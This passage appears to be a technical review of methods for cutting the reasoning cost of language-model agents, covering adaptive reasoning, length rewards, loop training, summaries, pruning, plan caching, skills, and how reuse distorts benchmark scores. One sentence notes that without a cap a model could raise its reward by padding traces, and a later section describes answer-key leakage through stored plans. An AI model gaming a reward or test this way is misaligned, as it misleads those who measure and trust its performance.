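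On ScienceWorld, the savings came from skipping reasoning on more than two-thirds of turns, although the agent wrote more on the rest, using 273 tokens per trace, up from 132 after fine-tuning alone. On DeepSearch, the agent still reasoned on about 94% of turns, and nearly all of the second-stage saving came from shorter traces, which fell from 259 tokens after fine-tuning to 117.

One ScienceWorld episode, a selected example, shows the behaviour the researchers were aiming for. The agent had to make violet paint, and on the first turn it reasoned at length and tried to pick up the red paint. The command failed because the paint was a liquid, so the agent reasoned again, more briefly, and poured the red paint into a glass cup. It then poured in the blue paint, mixed the two and finished the task without further reasoning.

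When Cheng and colleagues removed masking from RACE and kept only the training to end reasoning early, success fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.3 points on ScienceWorld, 7.4 on WebShop, 8.4 on AppWorld and 3.0 on DeepSearch. The agent wrote less than under full RACE on ScienceWorld and WebShop, with 124 reasoning tokens per episode on WebShop. It wrote more on AppWorld and DeepSearch, so training a model to end reasoning early doesn't reliably shorten its text.

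After the model was fine-tuned on shortened episodes, ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only success made its reasoning longer again. Reasoning tokens rose on every benchmark, from 3,330 to 8,574 per episode on AppWorld. The small models in *RAGEN* shortened their reasoning under a similar reward, so a reward that ignores length can make reasoning either longer or shorter.

Stronger models may have less to gain from RACE. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, with no training on these tasks, wrote 557 to 1,002 reasoning tokens per episode on the four benchmarks, fewer than RACE on every benchmark except WebShop.

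### Other ways to choose when to reason

*AdaptThink* (2025) trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly, depending on how hard the question is. The original experiments trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using only maths problems. Cheng and colleagues adapted the method to agents by letting the model choose on every turn. A successful episode earned a bonus of 0.05 times the share of turns without reasoning, so an agent that succeeded and skipped reasoning on six turns out of ten got 1.03 instead of 1. Unlike RACE, this reward doesn't indicate which turns the agent could safely handle without reasoning.

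*DART* (2026) needs no training. The model writes several quick answers with its reasoning switched off. If they agree, it uses that answer; otherwise, it reasons. In the version for agents, the quick answers are commands, so if they were all "wash the mug", the agent would do that without reasoning. A developer without the model's weights could do the same through an API, if reasoning can be turned off.

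The simplest approach is to tell the model in its prompt that it may skip reasoning, much as *ReAct* did for games. The table shows success and reasoning tokens per episode for all of these methods on Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | ScienceWorld | WebShop | AppWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5%, 2,210 | 15.6%, 2,713 | 46.2%, 3,134 | 29.3%, 1,281 |
| Permission to skip, in the prompt | 19.9%, 2,126 | 16.4%, 2,426 | 45.5%, 3,187 | 26.0%, 2,228 |
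| DART | 17.9%, 1,413 | 18.2%, 1,791 | 49.1%, 2,345 | 29.0%, 1,316 |
| AdaptThink | 64.5%, 1,252 | 44.6%, 748 | 68.7%, 2,381 | 33.5%, 1,481 |
| RACE | 73.3%, 1,403 | 53.4%, 535 | 65.1%, 1,900 | 35.0%, 822 |

Letting the model skip reasoning reduced reasoning tokens by at most 11%, and on DeepSearch it increased them by 74%. DART reduced them by 25% to 36% on three benchmarks but did not reduce them on DeepSearch, with little effect on success. These figures cover only reasoning tokens, so they probably leave out the extra commands that DART generates and then discards.

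AdaptThink and RACE succeed far more often than the other methods, mainly because both involve training on the tasks themselves. Compared with RACE, AdaptThink solved 3.6 percentage points more of the AppWorld tasks. On ScienceWorld, it solved 8.8 points fewer tasks than RACE but wrote the fewest tokens of any method.

Liang and colleagues used the model's internal state to decide when it should reason. At the start of each turn, they recorded the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes while reading the conversation. The change from one turn to the next is v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}, and the signal compares the directions of two successive changes:

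κ_t = (v_t · v_{t−1}) / (|v_t| × |v_{t−1}|)

κ_t is 1 if the state keeps moving in the same direction and −1 if it turns straight back. For example, if a state with only two numbers changes by (3, 1) on one turn and (−2, 1) on the next, κ_t is about −0.71. Failed episodes had more negative values on average than successful ones, so the harness switched reasoning on whenever κ_t fell below a threshold. It also switched it on for the first two turns, where κ_t isn't available.

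The tests ran Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The figures below are averages over the two models and two settings. The token counts include everything the models processed, not only their reasoning.

| When the model reasons | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
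| Every turn | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| First two turns, then when κ_t is low | 39.4% | 91,900 |

Liang and colleagues report that their method raised success from 24.1% to 39.6%, but the baseline is a model that never reasons, and the 39.6% takes the better of two internal signals in each of the four combinations. Compared with reasoning on every turn, the signal based on κ_t raised success by 4.1 points and used 12% fewer tokens. Even these figures may be too favorable, because the threshold differed between combinations and the researchers seem to have chosen it by trying several values on the same benchmark.

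Turning reasoning off for the whole conversation saved no tokens, perhaps because more of those conversations failed and failed conversations tend to run longer. Reasoning only on the first two turns did about as well on average as reasoning on every turn, though it did much worse with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks (28.0% compared with 36.4%). Neither this rule nor tracking κ_t requires training, but the rule needs only a switch for reasoning, while tracking κ_t needs a model whose hidden states the developer can read.

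### Rewarding shorter traces

A developer can also leave the model to reason on every turn but train it to write less. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, did this with a reward that depends on length. The model attempts each question ten times. The budget b is the median length of the correct attempts, so hard questions get a larger budget than easy ones. An attempt of n tokens earns:

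R = min(1, cos(πn / 2b) + 0.8) if it is correct and n < b, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens and five of the ten attempts are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 9,000 tokens. The two shortest correct attempts get the full reward of 1, and the other three get nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

Zheng and colleagues describe the reward as putting correctness first and length second, but it gives a long correct answer the same reward as a wrong one. If only one of the ten attempts is correct, its length is the budget, so it isn't shorter than the budget and gets no reward. The model then learns nothing from the question, which probably happens most often on the hardest questions.

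The results were nevertheless good on single questions. Training used 6,500 maths problems, and the tests covered maths, science, programming and following instructions.

| Model | Average accuracy, before and after | Average output tokens, before and after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8%, 82.8% | 23,065, 12,447 | −46% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2%, 85.5% | 16,863, 9,698 | −42% |
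| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.2%, 88.1% | 13,880, 11,187 | −19% |

The 35B model's score on the 2025 AIME problems fell by about three points, which the averages don't show. The results also depended on when training stopped. The 9B model's accuracy on those problems was stable for the first 16 training steps but dropped sharply after step 20, while its answers kept getting shorter.

HMPO comes close to the experiment missing from Zhai and colleagues' account of redundant reasoning. Its results support that account, since the models wrote much less text with almost no loss of accuracy.

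It is unclear whether this would work for agents. Zheng and colleagues tested single questions and looked only briefly at agents. They note that a budget suited to a self-contained question may be too small for an agent that has to plan its tool calls or recover from a failed action. They also note that an agent has to avoid deriving the same thing again on later turns. A limit on each trace doesn't prevent this repetition. A median taken over whole episodes would also penalise an agent for taking more turns, even if each trace was short.

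### Several actions for each trace

An agent that issues several actions after each trace needs fewer traces. In the Sokoban experiments by Shu and colleagues, the model could list several moves in one response, such as "move up; move right", and it saw the board again only after the harness had carried out the whole list.

The training method adds two incentives to waste fewer actions and turns. It multiplies the reward for solving the puzzle by the share of actions that changed the board, so an agent that walks into a wall on five of its 20 moves gets 75% of the reward. It also lowers the turn limit over time by setting it halfway between the average and maximum length of recent episodes. If recent episodes took 10 turns on average and 30 at most, the new limit is 20.

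The trained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, eventually solved puzzles in a single response that had previously taken it several turns. When every model had to answer in one response, it solved 78.6% of standard Sokoban puzzles. A model trained on the same kind of interaction without the two incentives solved 64.2%, and a model trained to write whole plans from the start solved 49.1%. On a bigger board, the model trained with the incentives solved 52.7% of puzzles, compared with 2.3% for the model trained on whole plans.

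Shu and colleagues report success rates but no counts of reasoning tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model reasoned less overall. Planning a whole puzzle in one response may take as many tokens as several short traces. Issuing many actions at once is also risky in less predictable environments, because the agent commits to all of them before seeing the result of the first.

### Training against repeated actions

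An agent stuck in a loop makes a new call, and often generates a new reasoning trace, each time it repeats an action. *DeLoop*, by Chen and colleagues, trains the model on its own loops. It counts a tool call as a loop if the agent made the same call earlier and got the same result. Each loop is paired with the first later action in the same episode that is different and isn't itself a repeat. If the agent tried to wash the mug twice under a dry tap and then went to the bathroom, the second "wash the mug" is the bad example and "go to the bathroom" is the good one. Training raises the probability of the good action relative to the bad one at the point of the loop. No one has to label the data, and the episode doesn't have to end in success.

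The main tests used CodeGym, with a harness that summarised the history whenever it grew past 4,096 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7, and the tokens per task by 47%. The success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. About three-quarters of the tasks still failed, so much of the saving probably came from failing sooner. Success rose more in the larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B, while their tokens per task fell by 35% and 29%.

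The contrast between the two actions mattered. Training the model only to imitate the good actions still left loops in 37.7% of tasks, and success fell to 21.3%. Reinforcement learning that penalised loops worked better, leaving them in 15.0% of tasks.

The results were less encouraging in some other environments. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B on loops from several kinds of task and tested it on four more benchmarks. Loops became rarer on all of them, but success fell from 7.0% to 5.8% on AppWorld and from 3.5% to 1.5% on ScienceWorld. The model rarely succeeded at those tasks even before this training, so these small changes are weak evidence of how a more capable agent would respond. The token counts also don't separate reasoning from other text, so it is unclear whether the model's reasoning became less repetitive along with its actions.

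### Calling a stronger model when the agent loops

A harness can treat a loop as a sign that the agent needs to reason. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, built an agent in which a fast model called Jev chooses most of the actions from a permitted list, without writing any reasoning. The harness counts how often the agent has taken each action in each situation, defined by things like its location and what it is carrying. When Jev proposes an action that the agent has already taken twice in the same situation, the harness blocks it and hands control to a large language model, which reasons about the task and takes two actions before Jev resumes. In the mug game, Jev could try the dry tap twice. If it proposed a third try, the large model would take over and might look for another tap.

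Yu and colleagues tested seven large models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on three text-based benchmarks with a limit of 100 actions. The benchmarks include MapReader, a navigation game, and a cooking game in which the agent must prepare ingredients according to a recipe. The figures for the large models are averages over all seven.

| Benchmark | Jev alone | Jev, with repeats blocked | Jev, with a large model taking over | Large model throughout | Cost saved by taking over only when needed |
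|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 71% |
| MapReader | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 31% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% | 94.3% | 46% |

Blocking repeated actions helped, but much less than handing control to a large model. On MapReader, blocking cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, but the agent still failed 38% of the tasks because it had no better plan. The timing of the handover also mattered. Success on MapReader was 99% when loops triggered the handover, but 74% when the large model stepped in at random for about the same number of actions. The random version handed over one action at a time instead of up to two, which may account for part of the gap.

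The method needs no training and no access to weights, and the researchers used the same settings with six different fast models. But it needs a harness that can list the permitted actions and recognize when two situations are the same. Both are easy in text games but would be much harder on a live website or in a large code repository.

The cheaper agent also takes more actions. On ALFWorld, GPT-6 Astra working alone solved every task in an average of 9.5 actions for $0.46. When Jev did most of the work, the agent also solved every task, for $0.05, but took an average of 27.1 actions. Under a 20-action limit like the one in *CLASHarness*, many of those runs would have failed.

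A handover triggered by repetition can also come too late. In the cooking game, GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 tasks on its own but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. All 17 failures followed an action by Jev that the agent couldn't undo, such as ruining an ingredient the recipe required. One such mistake was enough to fail the task, so there was no repetition to trigger the handover.

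## Can reasoning be stored and reused?

An agent can store reasoning as text and reuse it later in the same episode or on another task. This often cuts costs, but the agent may solve fewer tasks if the stored text leaves out something it needs or comes from a task that only looks similar. In one system that reuses plans, a looser rule for matching old plans to new questions halved the cost and lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 77.0%.

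Prefix caching reuses the server's computation for an unchanged prompt and doesn't change what the model reads. Stored text, by contrast, becomes part of the prompt, so it can help with a situation that isn't identical to the old one, but it can also mislead the agent. The terms are easy to confuse because *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) uses "context caching" for the reuse of computation, while *AgenticCache* (2026) uses "context cache" for stored prompts and responses.

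### Summaries within an episode

*InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an early method designed for single questions, trains models to reason in segments of up to about 4,000 tokens. After each segment the model writes a summary, and the next call contains only the question and that summary. The cycle ends when the model writes a conclusion or after ten rounds.

They compared this with the same models trained on the same solutions without the cuts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy rose from 74.8% to 78.9% and the average time per answer fell from 1.69 seconds to 1.43. The model wrote 13% more tokens, so the time saved must have come from shorter contexts. These measured times include reading each summary as new input. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy rose by 11 points but answers took slightly longer.

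*SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every command and observation in an agent's history and shortens only the reasoning. On each turn the model writes a trace, a short digest of the trace, and an action. The prompt contains every digest but only the latest two to five full traces. In the mug game, the digest of r_1 might be "find a mug, wash it, carry it to the study, put it on the desk", so the plan would stay in the prompt after the harness removed the 450-token trace.

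They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 2,200 software-repair episodes, with traces and digests written by a larger model, and then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = success × (1 + β × min(1 − L_short/L_full, γ))

Success is 1 or 0, L_short is the length of the history with digests, and L_full is the length it would have if it kept every trace. β sets the size of the bonus for a shorter history, and γ caps it. Without the cap, the model could increase its reward by padding its traces, because that would make L_full larger.

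| Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench Verified | Success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, no further training | 12.4% | 26.1 |
| Drop, no further training | 15.8% | 15.8 |
| Digests, after fine-tuning | 21.5% | 21.0 |
| Digests, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 24.1% | 24.6 |

The trained model wrote about 820 reasoning tokens per turn, 24% fewer than the 1,075 written by the untrained model under Drop, although the paper gives the reduction as 28%. But the trained model took more turns, so it used more reasoning per task, roughly 20,000 tokens compared with 17,000. It is unclear how much of its higher success rate came from the digests, because no model in the comparison had the same training without them.

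Lian and colleagues measured context length but not the cost of rebuilding the server's stored prompt. Their window moves forward on every turn. Wisznia and colleagues replayed recorded episodes with a five-trace window that also moved every turn, and it cost roughly 4 to 4.6 times as much as Keep. The replays left out SWE-AGILE's digests and training, so they give only a rough idea of what it would cost.

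The server can also discard finished reasoning without rebuilding anything. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide a trace into blocks and summarise each one. In their training data, the average block had about 1,150 tokens and the average summary 194. A modified version of vLLM deletes each finished block's keys and values while the model continues writing in the same call. On most of the models they tested, this cut peak memory for keys and values by a factor of two to three. With many requests running at once, a single GPU generated 1.75 times as many tokens per second.

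Accuracy on single questions fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 3.5 for Qwen3-32B. A copy of the 32B model trained on the same traces without summaries lost about half as much, so some of the loss came from the retraining itself.

To test whether the text of the summaries was enough, Kontonis and colleagues then kept Qwen3-8B's summaries but had the server recompute their keys and values without access to the original blocks. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, so the stored keys and values held information that was missing from the text. A harness that sends a summary in a new prompt loses that information. The loss might be smaller for a model trained to work from the text alone, because it would have to write fuller summaries.

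Developers who can't retrain a model can prompt it to write notes. Wisznia and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to write a visible memory note before each action on ScienceWorld. In two collections of runs, agents under Drop solved 11 of 73 and 14 of 81 tasks with notes, and 8 and 11 without them. Agents under Keep solved more without notes, 15 and 16. With full reuse, a typical Drop run cost more than three times as much as a Keep run if it included notes, and about 1.6 times as much if it didn't.

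### Choosing which reasoning to remove

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, shorten traces without training the agent or asking it for a summary. After each turn, the harness splits the new trace at its blank lines, and a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, scores each paragraph by how predictable its words are. The score is the average entropy of its tokens:

h = −Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v)

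p(v) is the probability that the second model gives to v as the next token. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it considers two tokens equally likely. The harness replaces the most predictable 80% of the paragraphs with a short marker and leaves actions and observations alone. In the mug game, a restated plan should score low because the second model has already read it, while the discovery that the tap is dry should score higher.

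DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted 260 tasks with and without this pruning.

| Type of task | Tasks | Reward, full traces | Reward, pruned traces | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 0.770 | 0.706 | +6.4% |
| Office | 50 | 0.818 | 0.776 | −2.5% |
| Security | 60 | 0.478 | 0.707 | −35.2% |
| Web | 70 | 0.721 | 0.699 | −37.2% |
| All | 260 | 0.699 | 0.718 | −25.5% |

The average reward rose only because of the security tasks. On the other 200 tasks it fell from 0.765 to 0.721. The choice of paragraphs probably doesn't explain most of the security gain. On a subset of 80 tasks, pruning raised the security reward by 0.28, but deleting all the reasoning raised it by 0.23, and deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised it by 0.20.

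The savings were also hard to predict. On the same subset, pruning cut total tokens by 17%, while randomly deleting 10% of the reasoning tokens cut the total by 60% and deleting 20% cut it by 44%. On a different set of 40 tasks, pruning increased the total by 7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "trajectory amplification", in which a small deletion changes the next command and so everything after it. The differences could also arise because this agent's runs vary a lot from one attempt to the next, even with no deletion.

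The paper reports reused input separately but doesn't price rebuilding the stored prompt. That cost should be small, because the harness prunes each trace before it first appears in a prompt and never changes it again. The token counts also seem to leave out the tokens used by the second model, which reads the history on every turn. Pruning stops when that history passes 42,000 tokens, so later traces in a very long episode stay at full length.

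Some smaller tests examined when an agent still needs its reasoning. From a fixed point in an office task, the agent scored 0.872 with either all its reasoning traces or only the latest one, but 0.675 with none. In another test, the agent had already saved the relevant code to a file. Deleting its reasoning did not change its score of 0.759, but the agent wrote 3,222 new reasoning tokens instead of 1,289. When the harness hid an error message that the agent had already seen, in all nine attempts the agent issued another command and got the same error.

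These tests cover only a few situations, but they suggest that a trace matters most while it is the only record of a conclusion, such as the four-step plan in the mug game.

### Who should shorten the history?

A harness can summarise the history automatically or let the agent edit it. Wisznia and colleagues compared these options using Qwen3.7-Plus on chains of five or six computing tasks. The history carried over from one task to the next, with a working limit of 32,000 tokens. In one version, the harness requested a summary when the history reached 24,000 tokens, and in the other, the agent could edit its history as a text file. The costs are API charges, so they include the summaries and the reprocessing of input after each change.

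| Tasks | Summary, Keep | Editing, Keep | Summary, Drop | Editing, Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (6) | 5 passed, $0.32 | 5 passed, $0.20 | 5 passed, $0.24 | 4 passed, $0.37 |
| Second group (10) | 9 passed, $0.41 | 10 passed, $0.74 | 8 passed, $0.37 | 9 passed, $0.32 |
| Third group (10) | 7 passed, $0.81 | 9 passed, $0.69 | 9 passed, $0.56 | 9 passed, $0.75 |

Editing cost 0.62 to 1.79 times as much as summarising, and the cheaper option under each policy changed between groups. Each chain ran only once per condition, so chance could explain the reversals. The harness also changed between groups. In the second group, it had to undo recent history 11 times when agents that edited under Keep exceeded the limit. Across all three groups, editing agents passed 46 of 52 attempts and summarising agents passed 43.

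A summary must also save enough on later turns to pay for itself. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 replaces 30,000 tokens of stored history with a 1,000-token summary, which it writes without reasoning first. Reading the history and writing the summary costs 4.6 cents, and sending the summary as new input costs another cent. Each later call saves about 0.6 cents, so the summary pays for itself after about ten calls. It would do so sooner on a model with more expensive reused input.

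### Plans from earlier tasks

Many requests need the same steps applied to different details. Zhang and colleagues built a system that stores these steps and reuses them as follows:

1. A small model reduces the request to a keyword. For example, a request to average the numbers in a document becomes "mean calculation".
2. The system looks for a stored plan with exactly the same keyword.
3. If it finds one, a small model fills in the details of the new task, such as the company and the year.
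4. If it finds none, a large model writes a new plan. If the run succeeds, the system removes the reasoning, names and numbers and stores what remains.

They match keywords because comparing whole requests gives too much weight to details. Two questions about the same company can look alike but need different steps.

Across several benchmarks, the system cost 50% less on average than using the large model for every plan, took 27% less time and kept 96.6% of the accuracy. On GAIA, a set of questions that need web search, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27 and accuracy fell from 37.6% to 37.0%. The small model alone reached 19.4%. Storing complete records of earlier runs worked less well than storing plans. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, accuracy was 72.0% with complete records and 85.5% with plans, because the small model handled the long, unfiltered records poorly.

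The system can also accept plans whose keywords are only similar. The next table shows the results on 100 FinanceBench questions.

| Keyword match | Questions that reused a plan | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| More than 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| More than 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

With the loosest matching rule, the agent reused a plan on 18 more questions than with exact matching and got about 8.5 more answers wrong. If nothing else changed, nearly half of the extra matches turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even exact matching may have lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report similar accuracy on questions with and without a stored plan, but accuracy was 92% when the store had room for only one plan and 85.5% when it had room for 100.

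After a match, the only safeguard seems to be the planning model's own judgement of whether the task is finished. *MeCo* (2026), which plans for teams of robots, adds a check. It first tries to adapt the plan from a similar earlier task without calling a language model, and calls one if this doesn't produce a valid plan. The check rejects plans that can't work, but a valid plan could still suit the new task poorly. *AgenticCache* instead relies on the order of plans. When an agent controls a robot or a simulated body, certain plans tend to follow one another, so the agent can often take its next plan from the store.

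### Reusable methods and skills

A stored method can apply to more tasks than a stored plan. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model solve 1,000 maths questions, review its own solutions and write down short named instructions, called behaviours. One is to count possibilities digit by digit to avoid missing cases or counting them twice. For a new question, the harness adds behaviours from the same topic, or those whose text is most similar to the question. Models then wrote up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens with equal or better accuracy. The 46% doesn't include the tokens that the behaviours add to the prompt, and the experiments used single questions rather than agents.

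Agent developers use a similar method called "skills". A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads for a certain kind of task. Loading every skill wastes tokens. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 1.52 million tokens on ALFWorld with a whole library in its prompt, and its success rate was 89.3%. When the harness retrieved only the relevant skills, the model used about 27,000 tokens and its success rate was 97.9%. Even a short index of the library adds tokens to every call, though *Learning by Doing* (2026) suggests that the savings on long tasks can offset these tokens.

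Creating a skill also uses tokens, a median of about 364,000 in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026). Each later use saved about 139,000 tokens compared with a skill written by a person, so it took about three uses to make up for the tokens used to create it.

The savings can disappear when a skill doesn't suit the task. In a sample of 49 tasks, *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents used an average of 1.91 times as many tokens with skills as without, although the median was 1.09. One task took 22 times as many tokens for a gain of 14 points, and another took 6.8 times as many for no gain. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) tested the effect of poor matches directly by splitting a skill library in half according to how useful each skill looked for the tasks. Agents given the more useful-looking half solved more of the tasks than agents given the same number of skills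 from the other half.

Developers can check skills before using them or remove the bad ones. *SkillLens* (2026) uses a second model to decide how the agent should reuse each skill, which requires extra model calls. *SkillOps* (2026) merges, repairs or retires skills that are redundant or out of date. This shortened the prompts of agents that retrieve skills but not those of a ReAct agent, whose prompts consist mostly of its own earlier actions.

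The best form of storage also depends on the goal. On 83 tasks, *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared raw records of earlier runs, stored workflows and skills. Workflows used the fewest tokens, while skills had the highest success rate.

### Carrying the whole history forward

The simplest way to reuse reasoning is to leave everything in the prompt when a new task begins. Wisznia and colleagues tested this on chained ScienceWorld tasks. Under Keep, agents with the old history solved 17 of 96 new tasks, compared with 30 for agents without it. The whole chain cost 40% less than fresh sessions, and the cost per solved task, counting every task in the chain, was about 17% lower.

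Every chain ended with a repeat of its first task. Under Keep, agents with the record of their first attempt solved 9 of 32, compared with 8 of 32 in fresh sessions, so even an exact match helped little. One reason may be that the old history discouraged reasoning. On the first call of a later task, agents with the old history wrote no reasoning in 84 of 128 cases under Keep and 117 of 128 under Drop, while agents in fresh sessions always reasoned first.

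The researchers also gave some agents a command that erased earlier tasks from the history. These agents solved 25 of 96 new tasks, close to the result for fresh sessions, but their total cost was also about the same. They used the command 45 times, nearly always at the start of a new task, but in half of the chains they never used it.

### What reuse does to a test score

Most evaluations start each episode from the same state, so one episode can't affect another. If an agent keeps plans, skills or history between episodes, its score also depends on which tasks came earlier and in what order. In one run of the plan-caching system, the first fifth of the FinanceBench questions cost $0.59 and the last fifth cost $0.21, because more stored plans were available by then. The system's average cost per question would probably be lower on a longer test.

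Reuse can also leak information about the answers. Zhang and colleagues store a plan only after a run produces a correct result. If the benchmark's answer key decides which runs are correct, the key influences later episodes even though the agent never sees it. Similarly, if an agent attempts each task eight times and stores a plan after its first success, the remaining attempts become easier, and the agent looks more consistent than it would be on a new task. *MUSE-Autoskill* describes a manual check of 50 generated skills for leaked benchmark content.

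An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by building the store from separate tasks and freezing it before the test. Didolkar and colleagues took their behaviours for the MATH benchmark from its training questions and tested them on different questions. But an evaluator can't use a frozen store to measure how well an agent learns during a test. That requires letting the store grow, running the tasks in several random orders and comparing the results with fresh sessions.

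Linked episodes also provide less evidence than independent ones. If the results within a chain have an average correlation of ρ, then n tasks in chains of m are worth about as much as this many independent tasks:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Wisznia and colleagues ran 160 tasks in chains of five. If the correlation between results in the same chain (ρ) were 0.2, the 160 tasks would provide about as much statistical information as 89 independent tasks. To account for this correlation, they resampled whole chains instead of single tasks when they calculated their margins of error.

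Evaluators should report the score with reuse next to the score and cost for fresh sessions. They should also report what the store contained at the start, whether grades affected what went into it, and how many episodes used it. Success rates for episodes with and without a match would show whether wrong matches are lowering the score. Evaluators should list the cost of building the store separately from the cost of using it, so readers can work out how many tasks it would take to recover the building cost.
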